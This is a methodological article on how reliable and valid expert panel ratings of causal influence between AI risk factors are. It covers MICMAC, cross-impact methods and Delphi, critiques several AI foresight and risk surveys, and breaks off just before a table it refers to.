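# How reliable are expert judgments of causal influence between AI risk factors?

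## What an expert panel is asked and how its answers can be judged

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often want to know which factors matter most for its risks, for example whether competition between developers shapes events more than regulation does. Measurements of such effects are scarce, so some research teams ask experts instead. A team lists factors and asks a panel "How strongly does X directly affect Y?" about every ordered pair. The order matters because regulation may do a lot to slow a race between developers while the race does little to bring about regulation. Each answer is an influence rating, usually a whole number on a short scale. Software then uses all the ratings to identify the main drivers, which are the factors that strongly affect the others.

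The ratings fill a table called the influence matrix, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns. Here is an invented example with five factors: racing between developers, the capability of AI systems, spending on safety, regulation, and serious incidents. A 0 means no direct effect, 1 a weak one, 2 a moderate one and 3 a strong one.

| Cause ↓ / Effect → | Racing | Capability | Safety spending | Regulation | Incidents |
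|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Capability | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety spending | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Regulation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Incidents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The imaginary panel thinks that racing has a strong effect on capability (3) and a weak one on regulation (1). It rates the effect of capability on racing separately, and lower (2). The diagonal is zero by convention because the panel doesn't rate a factor's effect on itself. The scale records only strength, so the panel would rate regulation's effect on racing as 2 whether it thought that rules slow developers down or that rules make them hurry to release products before a deadline. Not all panels use the same words for the numbers. In the guide by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, 2 means "average" and 3 means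 "strong", while in *A Linguistic Approach to Structural Analysis in Prospective Studies*, by Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues, 2 means "strong" and 3 means "very strong".

Each cell in the matrix should record only the direct influence of one factor on another. Racing, for example, scores 2 for its direct effect on incidents. Racing also raises capability, which raises incidents, but that route has its own cells, so an expert who includes it in the racing–incidents cell counts it twice. The expert has to imagine developers racing harder while capability, safety spending and regulation stay the same, and then judge how many more incidents would follow. Arcade and colleagues warn groups against entering a direct effect where the influence runs through another factor on the list, or where two factors move together only because a third drives both.

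A list of n factors gives n² − n ordered pairs, with one question for each pair. Five factors make 20 questions, ten make 90 and forty make 1,560. Gordon (1994) remarks in *Cross-Impact Method* that with forty factors "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". For 70 factors, Arcade and colleagues count almost 5,000 questions and recommend a seminar of two to three days. A group working through the list together for eight hours a day would have less than twenty seconds per question.

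Panels quickly answer no to most of those questions, so most of their ratings are zeros. In the experience of Arcade and colleagues, a satisfactory matrix has about 20% of its cells filled; Villacorta and colleagues cite a figure of about 30%. The invented matrix is much denser, with 17 of its 20 cells filled. Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, applies a related method to interacting global crises. In its *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), a zero can mean that the raters saw little or no influence, that they saw promoting and inhibiting effects which largely cancel, or that they were too uncertain to judge. Reading every such zero as "no effect" would therefore mistake some uncertain judgments for findings of no influence.

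### Where the methods come from

The practice grew out of forecasting in the 1960s. The Millennium Project's profile *Theodore J. Gordon* credits Gordon and Olaf Helmer with the first large study by the Delphi method (1964), in which anonymous experts answer a survey in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the panel's. In 1966 the two developed cross-impact analysis, which forecasts events using judgments about how they may affect one another. Gordon recounts that its first application was *Future*, a card game that Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away. Each card carried a possible event and its probability. A player rolled a die to decide whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over to see how much it raised or lowered the probabilities of other events. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, moved the procedure onto a computer, which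 ran it many times and counted how often each event occurred. In later studies experts supplied the numbers, typically by answering the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?"

Michel Godet and Duperrin took a different approach in a 1974 study of the future of nuclear energy in France. *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies* (Balouli, 2026) places this work in *la prospective*, a French school of foresight that treats the future as open and as something people can shape together. Godet's structural analysis ranks factors instead of forecasting events. Its panels rate influence on a scale like the one above, and the MICMAC procedure then multiplies the matrix by itself to include indirect influence, which reaches a factor through other factors. Balouli counted 26 English-language journal articles on MICMAC in 2016 and 197 in 2025. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle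 of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances in 2001 and published a detailed account in 2006. In this method, panels rate the effects of particular states of the factors, such as whether strict regulation would promote or restrict fierce racing. The ratings usually run from −3 to +3, so they show the direction of each effect. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) presents the method partly as a response to critics who held that expert judgments are no basis for complex quantitative calculations. The method still relies on expert judgment, but its arithmetic is simpler and more transparent.

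### Reliability, agreement and validity

Suppose an expert gives a 3 for how strongly racing raises capability. Test-retest reliability is how closely the same people's ratings match on two occasions, such as whether she would give a 3 again in two months, once she has forgotten her earlier answer. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's ratings match, such as whether her colleagues on the panel would also give a 3. Validity is whether the ratings are correct about the world, in this case whether racing does raise capability that strongly.

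People confuse these questions partly because the word "reliable" is used for more than one of them. Many psychologists call agreement between raters "inter-rater reliability", and in everyday speech a reliable judgment is one that can be trusted. Researchers can check repeatability by giving the panel a second questionnaire and agreement by comparing the panelists' answers, but checking validity requires evidence from outside the panel.

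A panel's ratings can be perfectly repeatable and unanimous and still be wrong. Suppose twelve experts all give the 3 in the invented matrix for the effect of incidents on regulation, and all give it again two months later. Then someone checks ten years of records and finds that governments passed new rules about as often in quiet periods as after serious incidents. The right rating would be 0, or at most 1. All twelve experts remembered the handful of incidents that were followed by a new law and forgot the dozens of others. The mistake also affects the ranking, because changing the 3 to a 1 lowers the row total for incidents from 6 to 4 and puts regulation, which had tied with incidents at 6, ahead.

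Poor repeatability or agreement, however, does count against validity. An expert who rates the same cell 1 in March and 3 in May was wrong at least once, unless the world changed or she learned something in between. Two experts who rate the same cell 0 and 3 cannot both be right if they understood the question the same way. The average of a scattered panel may still be close to the truth, so disagreement counts more against the individual ratings than against the average.

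Published work often shifts from one meaning to another. Arcade and colleagues report that around 80% of the results of a structural analysis only confirm what the group already thought, and they add that this "contributes in a way to validation of the method". It contributes very little, because the group supplied the ratings, so a match with its earlier opinions is closer to repeatability than to correctness. Their warning that "obtaining a consensus does not mean there is no mistake" is better founded. Villacorta and colleagues ran the usual MICMAC calculation and their own variant on the same ratings of 50 factors in the future of rural areas, got very similar rankings, and took this as confirmation that their approach is valid. The comparison shows that the new calculation closely reproduces the old one's rankings, but the two would agree just as easily if the ratings were wrong.

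*Analysis and Foresight of AI Scenarios in Iran's Sports Industry*, a study with 18 experts, lists "face validity" and a split-half reliability coefficient among its checks. Face validity is the judgment that a questionnaire looks suitable for its purpose, and a split-half coefficient measures how well one half of the answers matches the other half. Neither check tests the experts' ratings against real-world evidence.

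Delphi surveys rest on a similar assumption, stated in *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method*, that the consensus of a group of experts is more accurate than the judgment of individual experts. A Delphi survey alone cannot test this claim about validity, because it measures only how far the answers have converged. Health researchers use Delphi widely, but according to *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* they have no generally agreed criterion for when a panel has reached consensus.

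Gordon's probability format allows one further check, because probabilities have to fit together. Suppose a panel gives event n a probability of 0.5 and event m a probability of 0.6. Write P(n | m) for the probability of n if m happens. Then

P(n) = P(m) × P(n | m) + P(not m) × P(n | not m)

or, with the panel's numbers, 0.5 = 0.6 × P(n | m) + 0.4 × P(n | not m). The last probability must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in 0 gives the highest possible value of P(n | m), 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, and putting in 1 gives the lowest, (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.17. A panel that answers 0.95 has contradicted itself, and Gordon leaves it to the participants to decide which of their judgments to change. The check catches contradictions and nothing else, since a panel can be coherent and mistaken. Ratings from 0 to 3 do not offer even this much, because no combination of them is impossible.

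Cross-impact balances use the word "consistent" in yet another sense. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the ratings favour no other state more strongly than the one in the scenario, given the states of all the other factors. In Weimer-Jehle's worked example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions, and only 2 of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent. The test is strict, but it only checks scenarios against the ratings. Weimer-Jehle (2023) acknowledges this in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, where one section on the method's limits is titled "CIB Does Not Study Reality but Mental Models of Reality".

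### Why AI is a hard case

Checking a causal rating empirically requires cases where the cause was present and cases where it was absent, and for many links between AI risk factors there are very few of either. An epidemiologist can compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers, but there is only one race between the leading AI developers, and nobody can rerun it under stricter rules. Experts therefore reason from other industries, general theories of competition, or a few well-known events. Experts who draw on the same few events will tend to agree whether or not they are right.

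AI also changes quickly, which makes test results harder to interpret. Arcade and colleagues assume that the web of relations between the factors "remains quite permanent", and Weimer-Jehle lists an assumption of stable trends among the limits of cross-impact balances. In AI that assumption is doubtful even over a year or two. If an expert raises a rating from 2 to 3 after six months, she may be inconsistent, or she may have noticed that the link has become stronger. Repeating the questionnaire after a week avoids this problem, but the expert still remembers what she wrote. Change in AI is a bigger problem over long horizons. *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* builds four scenarios with a horizon of 2035, so the judgments behind them have to hold for years.

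The invented matrix also contains loops. Racing drives capability (3), capability drives incidents (3), incidents drive regulation (3), and regulation acts back on racing (2). In seven of the ten pairs of factors, each factor affects the other. An expert who has watched two such factors rise together cannot tell from that which one drove the other. When a group finds effects both ways, Arcade and colleagues advise it to favour the relation that seems more direct or more practical to act on. For racing and capability, following that advice could remove the 2 for capability's effect on racing, which may well be real.

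They also describe a "boomerang effect", in which the consequences of a change come back to amplify or weaken it. For example, a rule that slows the race may lead to fewer incidents, which would reduce the pressure to keep the rule. A panel that rates one pair at a time never has to consider the whole loop. A rating of a single pair also can't express an effect that depends on a third factor, and Gordon concedes that the important interactions may involve three or more events. Regulation might restrain racing far more in the year after a serious incident than in a quiet year, but a single rating of 2 has to cover both.

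## What studies of AI risk have asked their experts

Some studies of AI's future identify the main drivers even though their experts rated something else, such as how likely each development is or how much harm it would do. The claim about influence comes from a calculation or from the research team, so a large panel adds little support for it. Readers can check what the experts were asked, though the question is often in an appendix.

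The number of answers also helps show what a study asked its experts. Rating the influence of each of 24 factors on every other factor takes 552 answers per expert, while rating each factor's likelihood and impact takes only 48. A study that collected 48 answers per expert can't have collected a full set of influence ratings, even if its diagrams show arrows between the factors.

Influence ratings also record which factor acts on which, because experts rate both X's influence on Y and Y's influence on X. A judgment of whether X and Y could occur together has no direction, since it stays the same if X and Y are swapped.

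### Ratings of influence between factors

*Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* did have its twelve experts rate influence. Three were academics who knew futures studies and AI, and nine were professionals with at least five years of experience. They filled in three questionnaires in turn. In the first, they rated the importance and uncertainty of 25 factors, most of them from earlier publications. Twelve factors scored high on both, including government support, skilled staff, investment and geopolitics. The second questionnaire defined direct influence and listed these twelve factors in a grid, where the experts rated the effect of each factor on each of the others from 0 to 3, a total of 132 questions.

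The combined matrix has 144 cells, with 22 zeros, 33 ones, 38 twos and 51 threes. Twelve of the zeros are on the diagonal, so the panel saw a direct effect in 122 of the 132 pairs (92%) and gave the top score to 51 of them (39%). Arcade and colleagues expect effects in only about 20% of the cells. The first questionnaire probably explains part of the gap, since it had already removed the less important factors. The experts may also have counted indirect influence through other factors, which the definition should have ruled out. With so few zeros, the ranking depends mostly on whether the experts wrote 1, 2 or 3.

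The researchers don't explain how they combined twelve experts' answers to a question into one number. If they took an average, a 2 in any cell could mean that all twelve answered 2, or that eight answered 3 and four saw no effect.

The researchers chose six key factors from this matrix for the third questionnaire, which used the cross-impact balance method. In it, the experts rated effects between states of these factors, such as lasting, uneven or insufficient government support. Two of the four scenarios that the software Scenario Wizard produced, "AI Mirage" and "AI Transactions", have inconsistency scores above zero, so they are not fully consistent with the panel's own ratings. The researchers still present "AI Transactions" as a realistic path for Iran. They also call the bleakest scenario, "AI Vacuum", the most probable one under present conditions because the software gave it the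 largest weight, although they did not ask the experts for a probability in any of the three questionnaires.

The researchers treat agreement between the experts as a test of reliability, and they report a coefficient of agreement for each matrix. They report no repeat questionnaire and no comparison with outside evidence. The study therefore supports only the claim that these twelve people broadly agree that government support, infrastructure and a few other factors strongly affect the rest of the list.

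In a narrower study, *Identifying and ranking the drivers for improving and developing the application* (2025), 30 academics and senior managers rated factors in the use of AI in Iran's oil and gas industry, again from 0 to 3 and with MICMAC. The most influential factors included cooperation between IT units and operational departments, recruiting and training specialists, and the ability to connect smart systems to existing equipment. A senior manager may have seen several projects with and without such cooperation, whereas nobody has seen Iran's AI development with and without sanctions and regional conflict. So the managers probably had better grounds for their ratings than the experts in the broader study, even though the procedure was the same. The managers may also have favoured factors they control. The abstract mentions no check of reliability or accuracy.

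Both studies concern the development and use of AI more than its dangers. The larger expert surveys on AI risk asked different questions.

### Likelihood and impact

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions with 47 possible conditions in total. The dimension "race dynamics", for example, could take the form of cooperation, isolation, monopolisation or an arms race. They put all the conditions on both axes of a matrix, which at first looks like a very large cross-impact matrix, and discussed how the conditions depend on and influence one another.

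The survey asked two questions about each condition. The first was "Please provide your best assessment of the likelihood of the following condition occurring". The second asked, supposing the condition did occur, "what overall impact would you expect it to have on society and security?" Kilian and colleagues received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. They told respondents to evaluate each condition independently because they planned to work out the connections separately. The experts therefore did not rate the influence or consistency between conditions. Each expert gave at most 94 answers, while rating the influence of each of the 47 conditions on every other would have taken 2,162.

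Kilian and colleagues filled the matrix by averaging. If conditions A and B have impact scores I(A) and I(B), the cell for the pair contains

(I(A) + I(B)) / 2

and they treated the likelihood scores in the same way. An arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood. A decline in safety cooperation between AI companies scored 0.79 and 0.39. By this rule their cell holds an impact of 0.825 and a likelihood of 0.53. Those numbers stay the same when the two conditions change places, so they contain no information about whether an arms race causes companies to cooperate less. The 0.53 isn't the likelihood of both conditions occurring together either. If the scores are probabilities, as the text sometimes treats them, the chance of both can't be higher than the smaller one, 0.39.

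Kilian and colleagues base their claims about influence on correlations between the scores. The scores for race dynamics and type of developer, for example, had a correlation of 0.993. The researchers use a network of these correlations to identify eight to ten conditions with "disproportionate influence on the others". But a correlation shows only that two sets of scores rise and fall together. A respondent who is pessimistic about AI in general may give high scores to both arms races and power-seeking AI without thinking that either causes the other.

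The survey's wording could also have produced some of the correlation. The survey defined declining safety cooperation as a decline caused by growing economic competition, so respondents who accepted that definition and expected fierce competition had a reason to rate the decline as likely too.

The survey is still useful as a record of what its respondents expected and feared in 2022. They gave the highest impact score, 0.88, to a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or less. The arms race came second. But respondents were scoring harm to society, so the results show that they considered an arms race very serious, not whether it would drive any of the other conditions.

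Kilian and colleagues also compared respondents by self-reported expertise. Newcomers' scores varied widely, while those of intermediate and expert respondents lay closer to the average, which is evidence of agreement but not of accuracy.

### Severity and responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The experts rated 24 risks, but each rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

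Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. "Competitive dynamics", the study's name for racing between developers or states, had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

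The score for racing measures how much harm the experts expected from it. They may well have also seen racing as one of the main drivers of AI risk, but the score does not show this, because a factor can do great harm without having much effect on the other 23 risks. The paper describes no question about how strongly one risk changes another. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some risks interact, such as disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions, and that their categories treated them separately. They did not ask how likely several catastrophes were to happen together.

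The phrase "causal influence" appears in the study's section on responsibility. The experts rated how responsible each of seven types of actor is for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The types include developers of general-purpose AI, governance actors such as governments and standards bodies, and users. A web summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists three components of responsibility: obligation (how far the actor should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources), and causal influence (how far it "causes or contributes to the harms"). The experts gave a single rating for all three, which Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

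The experts' written reasons show how this affected the ratings. One expert gave developers a high score because they decide how a model is designed, while another held governments and regulators responsible because protecting the public is ultimately their job. The first reason is about cause and the second is about duty, but both lead to a 4 or a 5, so a high score for governments is poor evidence that experts think governments have much effect on a risk.

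The paper also defines causal influence inconsistently. In the introduction, it belongs to whoever lets the harm happen by failing to act. By that definition, a regulator that does nothing about a dangerous product has a great deal of causal influence, but an expert applying "causes or contributes" might give it little. Even if the experts had scored causal influence separately, their scores would have connected actors with risks without showing how one risk affects another.

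Saeri and colleagues counted experts as agreeing on a responsibility or vulnerability rating only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Experts met this standard mostly at the ends of the scale and disagreed more about moderate ratings. The three rounds do not test whether experts would give the same ratings again, because the survey software filled in each person's earlier answers and showed how the rest of the panel had voted. Experts whose ratings stayed the same may simply have left the earlier answer in place.

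Saeri and colleagues compare the panel's probabilities with estimates from forecasting platforms and find them broadly consistent to within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin, and the platforms' estimates are also opinions about the future. They add that the comparison is difficult because other forecasts define catastrophe differently, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

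### Estimates with and without a cause

One part of the MIT survey does come close to a causal question. The experts estimated the severity of every risk twice, first assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks from AI. The difference between the two estimates is the effect the experts expect those efforts to have. For competitive dynamics, their mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7%.

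Nobody knows which efforts the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the efforts short because they feared that a specific one, such as a share of GDP, would pull answers towards a number. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The ten-point drop can't be credited to regulation, safety spending or any other single factor, so it can't be used to fill a cell in an influence matrix.

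Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked about a much more specific cause. They modeled nine types of cyberattack, such as phishing, ransomware against small firms and sabotage of infrastructure. Each model includes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They first used records of past attacks to set these values for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They then asked how the values would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

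The team measured a system's ability by the hardest benchmark tasks it could solve. One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking exercises, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took on each. The other, BountyBench, uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each estimate therefore links the measured difficulty of the tasks a system can solve to the percentage of real-world attempts in which attackers succeed at a given step.

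An invented example shows what such an estimate does. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year

If an expert judges that an AI system would raise the success rate to 10%, the estimated damage doubles to $20 million. An expert who rates the influence of capability on incidents as 2 is making the same kind of judgment, but nobody could calculate the extra damage from that rating or say what evidence would show that it should have been 3.

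Estimates of this sort also stay useful for longer. A rating of how strongly capability "now" drives attacks goes out of date when a new model appears. According to the report, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench and its successor, Claude 4.5, about 60%. After a jump like that, the team can switch to the estimate for harder tasks without consulting the panel again, provided that defences haven't changed much since.

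Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals for only one of the nine models. They did this in two rounds with a discussion in between (the IDEA protocol). To produce estimates at scale, the team used experts simulated by language models, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The human experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. They also differed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable systems, which matter most for future risk.

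The team decided the structure of each model, including which steps an attack needs and that all of them must succeed, so the experts gave numbers for links they had not chosen. The team also fixed the direction of influence in advance, from AI capability to attacks, and nobody estimated whether more attacks would in turn change how companies build AI. Some steps have no suitable benchmark, so for social engineering (tricking people into giving access) the team had to extrapolate from tests of technical hacking. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

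### Whether states fit together

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, chose the scenarios in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025) by morphological analysis, without using ratings or estimates. This method lists the states that each factor can take, forms every combination and removes those whose states don't fit together. The team chose nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI systems can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States and China are in an escalating state-backed race. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

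The team itself, rather than a panel, decided which combinations of states to exclude. It judged pairs and triplets because checking all 512 whole scenarios would have taken much longer. For example, it ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, and excluding a single pair like this removes 128 of the 512 scenarios.

The team excluded scenarios with a race but no automated research because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority unless automated research was producing rapid gains. But the exclusion shows only that the race never occurs without the automation, which would also be true if the race came first and government money then produced the automation. A reader who sees only the surviving scenarios can't tell which causal order the team believed.

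The team excluded some combinations for reasons unrelated to causation. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible, but thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios small. Counting how often open models and misuse appear together in the final set would therefore greatly exaggerate the link between them.

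The team did make causal judgments at two other points. When it cut its first list of 25 factors to nine, it set some aside as "upstream" or "downstream". For example, it treated job losses as mostly a result of how autonomous AI systems become. It wanted the nine core factors to be as independent of one another as possible, but the later exclusion of the race without automated research assumes that one core factor depends on another.

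The second point was a review in which 20 outside experts commented on drafts and joined discussions. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some feedback suggested a long, tense stand-off, so the team kept both endings as separate scenarios. The two endings are more informative here than an influence matrix, which would have reduced the disagreement to a single number. However, they don't show how many experts held each view, and the team chose not to assign likelihoods.

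### The studies side by side

In the table, "direction" again means which factor acts on which.

| Study | What the experts rated | Did the question ask for direction? | Reliability or accuracy checks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* | 12 experts: influence of each of 12 factors on the others (0–3), then effects between states of six factors | Yes | Agreement between experts; no repeat ratings and no accuracy check |
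| *Identifying and ranking the drivers for improving and developing the application* | 30 experts: influence between factors in oil and gas (0–3) | Yes | None in the abstract |
| Kilian and colleagues | 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, for 47 separate conditions | No; the research team calculated the links | Spread of scores by level of expertise; timelines compared with earlier surveys |
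| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts: severity of 24 risks, vulnerability, and responsibility of actors | Not between risks; only for mitigation efforts as a whole | Agreement between experts; rough comparison with forecasting platforms |
| Murray and colleagues | 9 experts: values in one attack model, given AI of a stated ability | Yes, from AI ability to attacks, fixed by the research team | Spread between experts; comparison with simulated experts |
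| Centre for Future Generations | No ratings; the team judged which states fit together, and 20 experts commented on drafts | No | Expert comments on drafts; no measure of agreement or accuracy |

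## Choosing the factors and wording the question

A team that asks experts how one factor affects another has to define each factor and decide how far ahead the experts should look, whether effects through other factors count, and whether a rating shows if one factor raises or lowers another. Experts who hold the same view of AI can give different ratings if the questionnaire leaves any of this unclear.

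### Defining the factors and the time horizon

The factor "regulation", for example, needs a definition. One expert may think of the number of laws, another of how strictly agencies enforce them, and a third of rules in the United States alone. If the team averages their ratings, it combines answers to three different questions.

Arcade and colleagues have the group write a glossary before it rates anything. Each factor's entry contains the group's definition, the problems the factor raises, its trends so far, and possible breaks in those trends. The group can keep improving the glossary until the end of the study, but if it changes a definition after the rating has begun, the experts should rate that factor's row and column again.

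A definition works best when it names a level that anyone could check. In *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, Lyly (2020) asked five students how the COVID-19 pandemic might delay graduation. One factor, "course arrangements", had three states: up to 10% of courses online, 11–80%, and 81–100%. A team studying AI risk could define "more racing" as the leading developers halving the time between finishing a model and releasing it. This leaves out other signs of racing, such as spending on chips, but the experts would all be rating the same change.

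The team also has to limit the number of factors, because n factors need n(n − 1) ratings from each expert, or 1,122 for a list of 34. Adding one factor to a list of n adds 2n questions. Splitting "regulation" on that list into American, European and Chinese regulation would add two factors, and so 138 questions for every expert. Keeping one broad factor avoids the extra questions, but each rating of it then has to cover rules that may have quite different effects.

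Setting the time horizon means deciding which state of the world the experts should start from and how much time to allow for an effect to appear. *Matrix of Influence*, a guide for learners, tells groups to start from the current state, not a future one. If a serious incident leads to a law three years later, an expert who thinks about the next twelve months will rate the effect of incidents on regulation as 0, while one who thinks about the next decade may rate it as 3. The questionnaire should therefore give a date by which effects must appear.

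Starting from the current state leaves out links that may appear later, which is a serious gap in a study of AI. Automated AI research, for example, might affect regulation very little today and a great deal in three years. MICMAC has a separate "potential" mark for links that are absent now but could appear in the future, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page for software based on the method. A team that collects these marks can calculate its ranking with and without them to see which factors change position.

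### Direct effects and their sign

Experts asked "Does racing affect incidents?" will naturally think of every route by which it does. *Causal Order* (2023), a paper about using language models as causal experts, shows that this causes errors even with an imaginary expert who knows every cause and effect in a field. Suppose racing increases incidents only by increasing capability. The expert correctly answers yes, but a researcher who draws an arrow for every yes will then draw one directly from racing to incidents, even though racing has no direct effect on them.

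The paper proposes using such answers only to order the causes. The order racing, then capability, then incidents is correct even though the extra arrow is wrong. Ordering often fails for AI risk factors because they form loops. In the invented matrix, racing and capability affect each other, so neither comes first.

The question therefore has to exclude indirect effects, and the word "direct" may not be enough. The Iranian panel on AI development was given a definition of direct influence and still entered an effect in 92% of the cells. The question can be made more explicit by asking what would happen if racing increased "while every other factor on this list stayed as it is".

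Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on the list of factors. If the team deletes capability, the effect racing has through capability becomes direct, because it no longer passes through a listed factor, and the rating for racing's effect on incidents should rise. So the team has to finalize the list before the rating starts.

Asking for the sign (whether X raises or lowers Y) separates experts who think rules slow a race from those who think rules speed it up. It may also make the ratings more accurate, as it did for online volunteers in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (Ng, Lee and Lovibond, 2023). The volunteers saw 32 observations of a machine that had a light and sometimes gave an electric shock. In the first experiment, the shock came in 75% of the observations whether the light was on or off, so the light had no effect and the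 right rating was 0. The 57 people who rated the light from 0 ("has no effect on shock") to 100 ("definitely causes shock") gave an average rating of 56.8. The 62 who used a scale from −100 ("definitely prevents shock") to 100 gave an average of 39.3.

In the second experiment, with 239 people, the shock came in half of the observations, and the averages were 43.0 on the one-way scale and 17.0 on the two-way scale. Ng and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. People who believe that the light prevents shocks can't say so on the one-way scale. Many people avoid the ends of a scale, and 0 is at the end of the one-way scale. Someone who answers at random will average 50 on the one-way scale and 0 on the two-way scale. On a scale from 0 to 3, random answers average 1.5, which would look like a weak to moderate effect.

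These volunteers were judging a machine they had just seen, while AI experts judge links they have thought about for years, so the gap may not be the same size for experts. It probably matters less when a group leaves a cell empty if it sees no effect, as Arcade and colleagues recommend, than when each expert has to tick a number for every pair. The two-way scale reduced the error but didn't remove it. Still, the sign takes little effort to collect, and a team that doesn't need it for a calculation can drop it afterwards.

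A signed scale needs two extra answers, "both ways" and "don't know", so that a 0 means only "no effect". Lyly let the experts skip pairs they felt very uncertain about, or give a range such as "between 0 and 2". The MICMAC software described in *Frequently Asked Questions* lets users put a doubtful rating in brackets.

### Strength, probability and intervention questions

The quickest method is to have experts rate the strength of an influence on a scale. *Matrix of Influence* does this in two steps, asking first "Is there a direct influence of factor A on factor B?" and, if so, whether the influence is intense, medium or weak. The answers have a direction but no unit, so two experts who expect the same effect can rate it differently. For example, one might call a 20% rise in the number of incidents "strong", while another keeps the word for a doubling.

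Other panels give changes in probability, such as how probable a new law becomes if a serious incident happens. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, express the change as a cross-impact multiplier. For events A and B it is

P(A | B) / P(A)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. A multiplier of 2 means that A is twice as probable once B is known to happen, 0.5 means half as probable, and 1 means that B makes no difference. Experts can also choose from verbal labels that stand for ranges of the multiplier. In Lyly's study, +1 ("slightly increasing") covered multipliers from 1 to 1.3, +2 ("increasing") covered 1.3 to 1.69, and +3 ("strongly increasing") covered 1.69 to about 2.86. That gives the scale a unit, so that two experts who both choose +2 mean roughly the same thing.

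Experts find it hard to give multipliers that are consistent with each other. In Roponen and Salo's example of an invented island planning its electricity supply, the multipliers look reasonable, but the probabilities calculated from them for nuclear and renewable power add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Their method accepts such estimates and calculates the set of scenario probabilities that comes closest to them. These probabilities are consistent, though they may differ from what any expert said.

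An intervention question asks, "If X were changed and nothing else, would Y change?" It is based on the philosopher James Woodward's view that, roughly, A causes B if someone outside the system could change B by setting A to a different value. The change has to come from outside because if experts imagine that racing increased after a more capable model came out, they may picture effects of the model instead. They have to imagine that only racing changed, for instance because a new investor demanded faster releases. Like a strength question, an intervention question gives a direction, and its answer can be a yes or no, a rating or a number.

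### Why probabilities do not give direction

Suppose that an expert considers one country over the next three years. She thinks that the probability of a serious AI incident is 0.3. If there is an incident, she puts the probability of a new AI law at 0.6, and if there is none, at 0.3. The overall probability of a law is then

P(law) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39

and the multiplier for the law, given an incident, is 0.6 / 0.39 = 1.54.

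To calculate the multiplier the other way round, the expert needs the probability of an incident given a law. Both happen with probability 0.18, so

P(incident | law) = 0.18 / 0.39 = 0.46

and the multiplier for the incident, given a law, is 0.46 / 0.3 = 1.54 again. It falls in Lyly's range for +2 in both directions.

The two multipliers always match. P(A | B) is the probability that both events happen divided by P(B), so the multiplier equals

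P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

and swapping A and B leaves this unchanged. The two conditional probabilities do differ, at 0.6 and 0.46, and it's tempting to read the larger one as a sign that incidents cause laws. But they differ only because a law was more probable than an incident to begin with (0.39 against 0.3).

These numbers could have very different causes. Incidents may lead governments to pass laws. A new law may cause incidents by leading developers to rush out products before it takes effect. Or rapid progress in AI may make both more likely while neither affects the other. An intervention question distinguishes the three cases, as the table shows.

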